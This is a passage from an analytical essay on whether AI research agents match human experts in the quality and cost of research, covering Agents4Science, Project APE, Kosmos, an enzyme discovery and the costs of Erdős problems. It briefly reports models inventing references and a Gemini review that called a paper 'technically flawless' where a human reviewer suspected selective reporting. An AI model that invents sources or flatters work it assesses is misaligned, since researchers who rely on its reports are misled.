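The last of these problems is especially serious with AI. If someone tests 20 unrelated hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, and all are false, the chance that at least one looks true is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A language model can then write a convincing paper about it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Finance Scholarship* (2026), language models wrote several complete papers about the same pattern in stock returns, each with a different theory and citations to support it. A reader who saw only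 one of these papers would not know that the models could justify the other theories equally well. Mihail Velikov said in Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers* that human academics also invent hypotheses after the fact, but that AI changes the scale.

### What an agent can do without a laboratory

| Stage | Project with existing data | Laboratory project |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent can propose one | The agent can propose one, but it has to suit the equipment |
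| Data | The agent can download public data, while people supply private data | People or robots have to do the experiment |
| Analysis | The agent can write and run the code | The agent can do this once the data exist |
| Rival explanations | The agent can test those that the data can distinguish | Often somebody has to do another experiment |
| Writing | The agent can describe everything it did | The agent relies on other people's records of what happened |

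Robots can already do some of the physical work. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* describes Coscientist, a Carnegie Mellon University system that plans chemical reactions and carries them out with robotic equipment. But in most well-documented cases, the AI works only with data or people do the experiments.

Whole projects are also much harder for AI agents than individual tasks. In October 2025, Scientific American reported on a study of 57 agents that completed about 70% of individual scientific tasks but only 1% of projects that ran from an idea to a full report. An agent with a 70% chance of success at each step would complete thirteen steps in a row about 1% of the time. Current agents would probably do better than those in the study.

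### Agents4Science

That same month, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference for papers with an AI as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253. One human expert then read each of the 79 papers whose scores averaged at least 4 out of 6, and the organisers accepted 48. Almost two thirds of the complete submissions were about AI, and only ten were in physics.

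Authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from hypothesis to manuscript. AI did at least 95% of every stage in 23% of submissions and 15% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues infer that better papers tended to have more human involvement. That may well be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The conference appears to have accepted about 7 of the 59 submissions that met the 95% threshold (12%) and 41 of the other 194 (21%). A gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. AI did most of the work at every stage in nearly the same share of submissions (57%) and accepted papers (55%).

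The human reviewers liked some of the papers. An economics professor called a simulation of job markets "a really interesting paper in a fast-developing area". Reviewers found other work technically correct but uncreative. A review generated by Google's Gemini model described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while its human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only their positive results. Gemini's scores differed from human scores for the same papers by an average of 2.73 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

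In 56% of the submissions, an automated check failed to trace at least one reference. Some of these references were probably real works that the check missed, but several authors complained that their models had invented references.

Nobody compared these papers with the best in their fields, or even with ordinary human papers. Acceptance shows only that a paper was among the better ones in a pool of AI-led work.

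### Economics papers against leading journals

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is much more ambitious. According to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich because most policies are never rigorously evaluated. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, generates a research question, downloads public data, analyses them and writes the paper. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes eleven models that rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts. People don't intervene in individual papers.

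By April 2026 the project had generated 1,000 papers. It also releases its failures, as Zampa (2026) points out in *Following the Crowd*, so outsiders can count the attempts. They often can't do this for AI results in mathematics.

About three quarters of the papers use difference-in-differences. Suppose that employment grows by 5% in a region with a new training scheme and by 3% in a similar region without one. Researchers using this method would attribute the extra two percentage points to the scheme, assuming that the two regions would otherwise have grown equally. A computer can confirm the subtraction, but accepting the assumption requires judgement about the regions.

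In *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google language model, compared the papers in pairs without being told which ones humans wrote. The human-written papers won 83% of the comparisons. They came from the *American Economic Review*, one of the five leading journals in economics, and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, which is a step below.

Li then tried to assess ideas separately from execution, using 912 AI papers and 41 human ones. A model condensed each paper's introduction and abstract to a paragraph, and two models trained on past publication outcomes estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. The average was 47% for human papers and 17% for AI papers. Gemini scored the execution, where the gap was smaller, with 4.38 out of 5 for human papers and 3.84 for AI papers. The AI papers were about as good as the human ones at robustness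 checks, which test whether a result survives changes in the method. They were weakest at explaining why a policy had its effect.

Only 7 of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both measures. About a quarter of human papers would do so if the two measures were unrelated, because about half beat the median on each.

Zampa found that the AI papers also did better when their topics were close to a large existing literature. Zampa found no such pattern among the human papers, but 41 is a small sample. *HLER* (2026), which describes an economics system that keeps people involved, adds that full automation leaves APE with few checks on whether a proposed study is feasible.

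All of these scores come from AI models. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, collected 27,090 language-model evaluations of economics papers and found that the model could distinguish good papers from bad ones but was biased. The models that scored Li's ideas were trained on where earlier papers were published, so they may partly reward the way authors in top journals introduce their work.

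At least one human expert, the economist Joshua Gans, has reached a similar conclusion, though informally and mostly about theory. He writes that he can still easily recognise a high-quality paper, and that high quality never comes without human input. His example is a new theory paper by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors, which he admires for being easy to understand. He thinks most theory papers in the top journals are at a similar level.

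APE compares AI papers with excellent human ones, but only nine of the 41 human papers come from the *American Economic Review*. Most of the human papers therefore represent the standard of a strong specialist journal rather than the best few papers of a year. The AI papers still usually lost the comparison.

### Kosmos and other people's data

Economists can often download their data, but in much of biology researchers have to produce it first. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, starts once scientists have a dataset and a question. Its agents analyse the data and search the literature in parallel for up to 12 hours, and a shared record of their findings determines what they try next. Its reports link every statement to code or a published paper.

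In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three reports, without showing them the code or papers behind each one. The scientists judged 79% of the statements accurate overall, with 85% for data analysis, 82% for claims about the literature, and only 58% for interpretations that combined the two. The last percentage implies 11 correct statements out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 34% to 80%.

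A typical Kosmos discovery rests on 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five would be wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.794²⁵, or 0.3%. Errors probably cluster, which would make fully correct discoveries more common than that. Some errors also don't affect the main conclusion.

#### A test with a hidden result

In one of the better tests, Kosmos received data from a then-unpublished study. Researchers had activated certain neurons in mice, which cooled the animals' brains and protected them from injury. Measurements of the brain's chemistry suggested to the researchers that the cooled cells were recycling more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos reached the same conclusion, and nine of the fifteen molecules it ranked highest were also in the researchers' top fifteen.

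Kosmos then ruled out the possibility that the cells were making more of these building blocks from scratch. The data couldn't support that conclusion because they showed only how much of each molecule was present at one moment, and determining the rate of production requires measurements over time. A human team could go back to the laboratory for those measurements, but Kosmos had only the dataset.

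Mitchener and colleagues present four other results as new. In one, Kosmos found that as mice age, neurons in a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early become less active in making flippases. These proteins keep a certain molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. On the outside, the molecule signals immune cells to destroy the neuron. A second mouse dataset showed the same pattern, though more weakly, and human data showed a similar trend. This is good evidence that the changes occur together. Showing that one causes the other would probably require altering the proteins in living cells and observing the effect.

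#### The work left to people

Scientists chose the questions, collected the data and cleaned them. In early runs, Kosmos pursued different findings depending on how people had prepared the same kind of data. Experts then had to pick out the valuable results, because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

Collaborating scientists, several of whom co-wrote the Kosmos paper, estimated that one full run of Kosmos did the equivalent of six months of their research. A separate calculation gives 4.1 months, counting two hours for each analysis and 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers Kosmos reads. Reading accounts for more than half of that time, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers for one project.

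Checking every claim in a report would also take an expert about a month, at two hours per claim. Each report contains three or four discoveries, with 75 to 100 claims in total.

The collaborators rated the findings for novelty and depth, but nobody compared the reports with the best papers in their fields. Still, the hidden test shows that Kosmos can sometimes reach a conclusion that specialists considered worth publishing.

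### The enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that its new biology laboratory had followed up with experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) attributes the discovery to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on this, found more than 200,000 relevant genes and narrowed them to 20 candidates. One agent noticed short stretches of DNA repeating at regular intervals beside one of the genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats first drew biologists' attention to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system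 that they later turned into a gene-editing tool.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system, which the company calls ART.

People did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found that the cells made small RNA molecules from them, as data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria had suggested. But nobody knows what the system does, and Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the researchers hadn't shown that the enzyme is active or uses these RNA molecules.

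Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the system could be a new gene-editing mechanism. Outside biologists were interested but cautious. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the findings "very interesting preliminary results" but said that they didn't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released. The results were in a preprint that no journal had reviewed, and no outside expert is known to have ranked the work against the best papers in molecular biology.

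#### The Copenhagen group's account

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had also been sharing the research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre said he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript to Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

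Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first claim doesn't contradict him. There is no public evidence that his drafts reached the model through training, but outsiders can't check. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof left the same question open.

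If Mestre is right that the two findings are "essentially the same", Claude's is less original than Anthropic suggested, but more likely to be real if the two groups worked independently. In that case, the agents found in 21 hours something that specialists had thought worth years of work. Mestre's four years covered much more than Claude's search, so we can't conclude that the agents were hundreds of times faster.

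### What a fair test would need

A test in these fields could begin like the shadow evaluations in machine learning, with a question whose answer specialists have found but not published. The specialists should never have discussed the answer with an AI system, or the organisers should use a model whose training ended before those discussions. Mitchener and colleagues took a similar precaution with another Kosmos result. A preprint containing the human answer was already online, so they repeated the run with models trained before it appeared and got the same main findings.

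The organisers could also hold back half of the data and have the agent commit to one claim before anyone tests it on the hidden half. An agent that tries 20 false hypotheses has a 64% chance of finding one that looks true, but that claim has only a 5% chance of passing the second test, so the chance of a false discovery falls to about 3%. However, smaller samples miss more real effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full data has only about a 51% chance with half the data.

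Replication is needed to catch mistakes that affect both halves of the data, such as using a faulty instrument or comparing two regions that were never comparable, because the hidden half can't reveal them. In laboratory science, a second group could repeat the experiment using only the agent's written instructions, which would also test whether the paper explains its method properly. Economists can't repeat a policy, so they would have to look for the same effect in another place or period.

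Finally, the judges need the full record: the prompts, every analysis the agent tried, the failed runs and the notes of whoever handled the samples. Sachs (2026) points out in *AI researchers are coming* that research involves dozens or hundreds of small decisions, which are hidden when an AI makes them. An agent's software can keep them visible by logging every step, whereas people rarely write down every analysis they abandoned.

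Someone still has to read the logs, and AI may not be ready to do this alone. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared how well teams assessed whether social science results were reproducible. AI-led teams did worse than people assisted by AI, who did no better than people working without it.

To find out whether an AI paper matches the best human papers of a year, the organisers would have to put the human papers through the same checks. Some human papers would probably fail too, and testing only the AI papers would hold them to a higher standard than journals do.

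## What cost parity with human experts means

Comparing costs requires the same even-handedness as comparing quality. For AI and for people alike, the quantity to compare is

cost per success = spending on all attempts / number of results that meet the standard.

AI reaches cost parity when its cost per success is no higher than that of human experts, with both held to the same standard and the same expenses counted for each.

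Whether AI matches human experts on cost depends heavily on the standard the work must meet. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that worked through an easy set of 244 theorems for $1.44 with one small model and $2.25 with another, which is less than a cent per theorem. No mathematician could work that cheaply, but journals would not publish these proofs.

AI may also be cheaper than human experts for work at the level of a doctoral student. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes how Timothy Gowers asked the model to improve a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Gowers compared the new result to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis. Rajagopal wrote that he would have been proud to find the model's key idea "after a week or two of pondering", and the model took less than an hour. At $100 an hour, a week or two of an expert's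 time costs $4,000 to $8,000, well above the combined cost of the model's fee and Gowers's time checking the proof. This is only one case, and people are less likely to write about the model's failures.

### What to count

| Cost | For AI | For people |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself | Inference | Salary and benefits for time spent on research |
| Experiments | Rented GPUs, laboratory work | Computing, equipment, laboratory work |
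| Failures | Attempts that produce nothing good enough | Abandoned projects and papers that fall short |
| Guidance | People who choose problems and pick out promising results | Supervisors and colleagues who give advice |
| Checking and writing | Experts who check the result, trace its sources and rewrite it | Referees, since the authors' own work is already in their salaries |
| Overhead | Engineers and software | Offices, libraries and administration |
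| Preparation | A share of the cost of training the model | A share of the cost of years of education |

A professor's salary also pays for teaching, so that part has to come off the human side.

The bet's cost limit covers only inference, and the two sides never clearly settled whether failed attempts count. An AI paper could therefore meet the limit and still cost more than a human one if experts had to spend months making it readable.

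Whether to include preparation depends on the decision someone is making. A company that already has a model pays only the marginal cost of another paper, which is mostly inference. A company deciding whether to train the model should look at the average cost, including training. Suppose training costs $1 billion, and one thousandth of the model's use goes into mathematics and yields 400 good results. Training then adds $2,500 to the cost of each result. A doctorate that costs $400,000 adds $8,000 to the cost of each paper if the mathematician writes 50. Both amounts are small, but they would be much larger for a model used only for mathematics, or for a mathematician who left research after two papers.

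Marginal cost also rises as the easy problems run out. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on the 492 conjectures about number sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had tried earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The paper gives an average cost of $10 per resolved conjecture, which seems to cover only the successful attempts. If the other 345 attempts all ran to the limit, the cost including failures was about $127 per resolved conjecture.

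The next success would cost even more. In Adamczewski's tests, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by about ten percentage points. Around the $50 limit, one extra dollar therefore adds about

0.10 / (50 × ln 10) = 0.00087

to that share. The extra dollar goes only to the 70% of conjectures that are still unsolved, so it costs 70 cents per conjecture on the list. Dividing 0.70 by 0.00087 gives roughly $800 for one more solution, about six times the average.

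Outsiders also see only the price of using a model, which can be higher or lower than the provider's cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because customers used it more than expected.

Prices for unreleased models are even less certain. When Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on Thomas Bloom's 68 favourite Erdős problems, it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually cost between $545 and $572. Epoch AI later corrected its results and excluded one solution that had gone over the limit.

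### What an Annals paper costs people

Litt didn't show a calculation under Besiroglu's market for his rough estimate of $100,000 per Annals paper, but it is easy to try one.

Suppose a leading mathematician earns $200,000 a year. Benefits add 30%, and university overhead adds 50% to the combined cost of salary and benefits, for a total of $390,000. If she spends half her time on research, her research costs $195,000 a year, so Litt's $100,000 would pay for about six months of it.

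Litt's estimate is plausible for a single paper that goes well. But if she writes one paper at the level of Annals every three years, and all her research time counts towards it, the cost is $585,000. If two thirds of that time goes into other papers that are worth having in their own right, the cost falls to $195,000. A co-author who did as much work would double any of these figures. The estimate therefore looks reasonable as a marginal cost but rather low as an average.

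Choosing a top mathematician also leaves out many failures. Most professional mathematicians never publish in Annals, so their cost per success at that standard is undefined. Counting only those who succeeded is a bit like pricing AI research by its successful attempts alone.

As a broader check, official US statistics imply average research spending of about $214,000 per article. The National Science Foundation's survey of universities put their research spending at $97.8 billion in fiscal year 2022, and the foundation counted about 457,000 science and engineering articles from the country that year. Mathematics is cheaper than most fields because it needs little equipment. Mathematics and statistics together receive roughly 1% of the money, and if they produce about 2% of the articles, their average is a little over $100,000.

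The match with Litt's figure is mostly a coincidence. The average mathematics article is far below the level of Annals. The survey also leaves out much of the research that professors do on their ordinary salaries, which fund a lot of mathematics. Some of the articles also come from authors outside universities.

The cost per paper is much higher if all the spending, including spending on failures, is charged to the best papers. If mathematicians in the United States write 100 papers a year at the level of the leading general journals, the same spending comes to nearly $10 million for each. This method is harsh, because the other 9,000 or so papers have some value. But a critic would apply it to an AI company that attempted thousands of problems to get a few important results, even though the company's lesser results may have some value too. One trader on the market calculated that AI could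 match the yearly output of Annals for $4 million, at $100,000 per paper.

### Prices that leave out the failures

In 2024 Sakana AI put the cost of a paper by the first version of the AI Scientist at about $15. The developers' guide for the second version listed $15 to $20 for a run of experiments and about $5 for the writing. At those rates, the 30 runs and 37 manuscripts behind the 2025 workshop submissions would have cost between $600 and $800. Only one paper scored well enough for acceptance, so the cost per success was about thirty times that of a single paper, excluding GPUs and the developers' time.

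Backlist quotes DeepMind as saying that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". It is unclear whether this means per problem attempted or per problem solved. At $300 per attempted problem, each solution cost about $12,000. If the figure covers only the solved problems, nobody outside the company knows what the failures cost.

OpenAI's $2,000 cost figure for its ten August results is also ambiguous. Willison took it as the price of each result, while thezvi took it as the price of all ten. The wording favours thezvi's reading, an average of $200 each, because OpenAI referred to the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems".

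On either reading, the sum covers only the search for the solutions, not the manuscripts or the Lean proofs. The ten results came from a version of Astra, not Sol, so the same tokens would cost about twice as much at Astra's later prices.

The unstated number of failures could matter more than any of this. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI would spend more than $100,000 per result only if it solved fewer than 1 in 500 problems at $200 each, or fewer than 1 in 50 at $2,000 each. A rate below 1 in 500 seems unlikely for a model this strong, but 1 in 50 is not far from Astra's success rate on Bloom's problems, so that case is harder to dismiss.

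Some projects have cost as much as the bet's whole budget. Willison mentions that Anthropic had just used $100,000 of tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography with its Mythos Preview model.

#### Three hours of ChatGPT Pro

OpenAI's October average was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, which Free Press Journal said "points to a very different economics of research output". But the average doesn't show what a result cost in money, and Engadget notes that OpenAI gave no computing times for individual problems.

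If OpenAI spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems, including the failures, it used about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families of results. For a family to cost $100,000, each hour would have to cost about $3,100, which is far more than any plausible price.

The cost per success rises quickly under a higher standard. If only four of the 372 families are at the level of Annals, each success took 3,000 hours and cost more than $100,000 if an hour costs more than $33. The calculation also assumes that failures took no longer than successes, but a model that is stuck may run until its time is up, while one that recognises a solution can stop early.

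### Five solutions for $220,000

The best figures for hard problems come from Epoch AI, because it reported failed attempts too. Astra solved five of Bloom's problems, and all its attempts, including repeats, cost over $220,000 in total. That is an average of over $44,000 per solution, well below the $100,000 in the bet.

Astra's 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the spending. Counting only the cheapest success on each problem, the total is about $1,600. A company could truthfully announce that its model had solved five important open problems with $1,600 of tokens, although the real cost was more than a hundred times higher.

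The cost per solution also rose steeply, which the average doesn't show. In the benchmark run, Epoch AI counted two solutions for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. The other $200,000 or so produced three more, at about $67,000 each. Some of that money went to solving the same problems again and trying different set-ups, so a more focused effort would probably have cost less.

#### Adding the experts

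Astra wrote its proofs in Lean, so nobody has to referee them for correctness. But *FrontierMath Erdős* says experts have not yet properly "digested" the proofs. It describes Bloom's summaries as placeholders until people prepare ordinary papers with full details and context. For one of the five proofs, Bloom had to reinterpret the argument in terms of lattices before it seemed natural to him.

Suppose that turning a Lean proof into a good paper takes an expert two months, or 320 hours. At $100 an hour this costs $32,000. Two referees who spend 40 hours each on its importance and explanation add $8,000. The total for each solution is then

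$44,000 + $32,000 + $8,000 = $84,000.

This is still less than $100,000, but nearly half of it pays for people.

#### Whether the solutions are at Annals level

Bloom chose problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a "high-level journal". Many such journals are less selective than Annals. The strongest candidate is problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property. Erdős believed that no set could improve on them by more than a constant factor, but Astra disproved this.

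No panel has compared the five solutions with Annals papers, so the number that meet the standard is unknown.

| Solutions at Annals level | Computing for each | With $40,000 of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $44,000 | $84,000 |
| 4 | $55,000 | $95,000 |
| 3 | $73,000 | $113,000 |
| 2 | $110,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 | $220,000 | $260,000 |

At least three of the five must be at Annals level for the computing cost to stay below $100,000, or at least four if the cost includes the human work. That seems a lot to expect, because Bloom chose the list by a lower standard.

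Three of the five problems are about graphs, so they wouldn't count as number theory under the bet. But dividing all $220,000 by the remaining two would overstate the cost per problem, because much of the money was spent on problems outside number theory.

### A tenfold change in the success rate

If each attempt costs $300, the success rate has the following effect:

| Success rate | Computing per success | With $40,000 of human work |
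|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,000 | $41,000 |
| 3% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.3% | $100,000 | $140,000 |

A success rate ten times lower than in the middle row nearly triples the total cost, while one ten times higher cuts it by only 18%. Once computing is cheap enough, better models can't reduce the total much further unless they also reduce the human work.

Astra's true success rate in the benchmark run could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, so each success could cost between $3,000 and $75,000 in computing.

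### The cost of human checking

Without a formal proof, somebody also has to read the answers that turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Let c be the cost of an attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. Let r be the cost of checking one claimed result, q the share of claimed results that meet the standard, and w the cost of writing up a good one. Then

cost per success = c/p + r/q + w.

If checking one claimed success takes 40 hours of an expert's time, so that r is $4,000, then checking costs $8,000 per real success when half the claims are correct and $80,000 when only one in twenty is. A model whose claims of success are often false can therefore be expensive to use even if its tokens cost almost nothing.

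Epoch AI calls checking ordinary written proofs "extremely labor intensive". *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions for First Proof's second batch, with two or three referees for each, or roughly 80 to 120 reports in total. At ten hours per report and $100 per hour, the grading would have cost $80,000 to $120,000, or over $11,000 for each of the seven problems with a passing solution. The organisers would have to pay for most of this again to test a new system.

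Kevin Buzzard's sample of OpenAI's October papers gives a similar figure. Fully refereeing all 30 manuscripts at $4,000 each would cost $120,000, or about $17,000 for each of the seven he found significant.

Bad writing raises r directly. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that complex numbers can serve consistently as coordinates on it. The result would settle a well-known question in geometry. He wrote the nearly 100-page paper with Claude, and Quanta Magazine reports that the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found it very poorly written. A specialist might spend weeks on such a paper before knowing whether it was worth the time.

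These costs rarely appear in a company's accounts because referees usually work unpaid. If AI greatly increases the number of papers, mathematicians will bear much of the cost. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which would cover a small part of that cost.

### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper papers

The computing cost of a finished result is

price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success.

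A rise in the other terms can cancel out a fall in the first. If tokens become 90% cheaper but a new model uses thirty times as many, each attempt costs three times as much.

In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. But the following month, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation had raised its estimate of what OpenAI's o3 cost on a set of visual puzzles from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. In its most expensive setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt.

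The two estimates measure different things. Epoch AI asked how much it costs to repeat what an earlier model could do, and that price tends to fall quickly. The o3 figure was the price of getting the best score available at the time, for which a company may be willing to spend far more than before. (The tenfold rise was also a correction to the estimate, not an increase in what OpenAI charged.)

The evidence from 2026 shows the same split. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) gave several models the same simple program for writing Lean proofs and tested them on 100 research conjectures that people had already solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol needed less than $9. An earlier DeepMind system had solved the same number with a limit of $100. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, solved 64 for about $5 per problem.

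Part of the saving came from the software around the model. Moalla and colleagues note that a token the model writes can cost up to 100 times as much as one it rereads from a stored context, so a program that reuses its context can be much cheaper. On some problems, extending one attempt also cost less than restarting several times.

However, the price per token has risen among frontier models, with Astra costing about twice as much as Sol. Sol solved none of Bloom's problems at $300 per attempt, while Astra solved two. Astra made the finished result cheaper despite its higher token price because it succeeded more often.

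Research papers are closer to the second kind of spending. A novel result has to go beyond what earlier models could do, so the cost of repeating last year's results is a poor guide to the cost of next year's papers. It is a better guide to the cost of meeting a fixed standard, such as the level of Annals in 2025, provided enough problems at that level remain unsolved.

### When nobody can calculate parity

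If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This happened in the shadow evaluations, where experts rejected both machine learning papers. The two main agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* each used less than $1,500 of model credits, but that amount plus GPU time is not the price of an AI-written conference paper, because neither paper met the standard. The experts also needed days to grade each paper, so the review may have cost more than the model credits.

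Failures do give a minimum if there are enough of them. After n failures in a row, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, as long as n is fairly large. If each attempt costs c, the cost per success is therefore probably at least

c × n / 3,

or a third of everything spent so far. Each of the other four models that Epoch AI tested failed on all 68 problems at a limit of $300, which implies at least $7,000 or so per success. Astra's own figure was $10,000, so the test doesn't prove that the other models are more expensive. Two rejected papers set no useful minimum at all.

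The cost of a human solution can also be undefined. Mathematicians worked on Erdős's first problem for 95 years without settling it, and Astra's cheaper solution cost $405. A cost ratio would make AI infinitely cheaper on this problem, but it couldn't be used to predict the comparison on the next one. There are other open problems that neither humans nor AI have solved.

Testing AI systems and human experts on the same new problems would also allow a fair comparison of costs, if the organisers divided each side's total spending by its number of successes. The list of problems would need to be long enough for each side to solve at least one. Each field would need a separate comparison, because AI could be far cheaper than people at finding counterexamples in combinatorics, while in areas where its papers never reach the standard, its cost per success couldn't be calculated.

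## Forecasts of when, and whether mathematics is a guide to other fields

Many published forecasts concern AI-written research, but few cover the whole claim. Some concern only whether a journal will publish a machine's paper, while others concern whether AI will do most of the research in a field. The predicted dates differ by years, partly because the forecasts are about different events.

### One subject, several questions

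The closest match is Besiroglu's market on the bet itself, which stood at 63% in October 2025, fell to 56% by December and returned to 63% in April 2026. The April price is the last one known, and it dates from a month before an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

Oddly, the price hadn't risen by April, even though Litt, the only judge, had written in February that he expected to lose. One reason may be that Manifold uses play money and this question ties it up for years. A trader who was 85% sure that Besiroglu would win could expect to turn 63 units into 85 over four years, a return of about 8% a year, and may have seen better uses for the money.

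In December 2025, Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave AI an 85% chance of producing an Annals-quality number theory paper by the end of 2029, with the same budget and judge as the market, where the price was then 56%. The wording is almost identical, so most of the gap is real disagreement. But they gave only a 40% chance to a second claim for Litt to judge, that by the end of 2028 AI would do research at least as well as most professional mathematicians in every area of mathematics. This claim sets a lower standard of quality, but it is harder in other ways, because the AI must be publicly available, make its own definitions and conjectures, and have no niche in which it fails. One trader on the market made a similar distinction, giving AI a better than 70% chance of being competitive with human mathematicians but less than a 35% chance of being dominant.

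On Metaculus, another forecasting site, the median date in June 2026 for *When will an AI-written paper first get published in a top 50 scientific journal* was November 2027, with a range from August 2026 to May 2030. The estimate for a paper in Annals with a computer as an author was December 2028. An AI might meet that condition by contributing one lemma to a human paper, but it could not meet it even by writing the best paper of the year if the journal accepted only human authors.

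Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* concerns common practice in AI research. Three judges are to decide whether an agent, given a single high-level goal, did the research for each of the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026. A person may approve, reject or redirect the work, but any hands-on help must total fewer than ten short instructions. The market resolves to yes if at least ten papers pass. In March 2026 its creator had named only one judge, and the criteria did not specify who would pick the 20 papers.

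| Question | Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals-level number theory papers for $100,000 each, by March 2030 | October 2025 | 190 traders | 63% | Besiroglu |
| The same | December 2025 | 197 traders | 56% | Besiroglu |
| The same | April 2026 | 293 traders | 63% | Besiroglu |
| An Annals-quality number theory paper for $100,000, by the end of 2029 | December 2025 | 2 | 85% | Ren and Khoja |
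| AI at least as good as most mathematicians in every area, by the end of 2028 | December 2025 | 2 | 40% | Ren and Khoja |
| AI-written paper in a top-50 journal | June 2026 | 23 | November 2027 | Metaculus |
| Computer as an author in Annals | June 2026 | 32 | December 2028 | Metaculus |
| AI-authored paper at one of three leading machine learning conferences, before 2028 | June 2026 | 118 | 63% | Metaculus |
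| At least half of the top AI papers of December 2026 mostly autonomous | March 2026 | 25 traders | 11% | Manifold |

The 11% in the last row is compatible with the much higher figures above it. Researchers may want to keep control of their best projects even if an agent could do them alone, and most papers published in December 2026 rely on work from earlier in the year.

### What AI researchers expected

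The largest surveys predate all of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Each answered questions about four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task in 2023. The tasks included proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, producing a machine learning paper and solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The paper plots these three on its chart of distant milestones, which runs to 2150 and also includes replacing surgeons.

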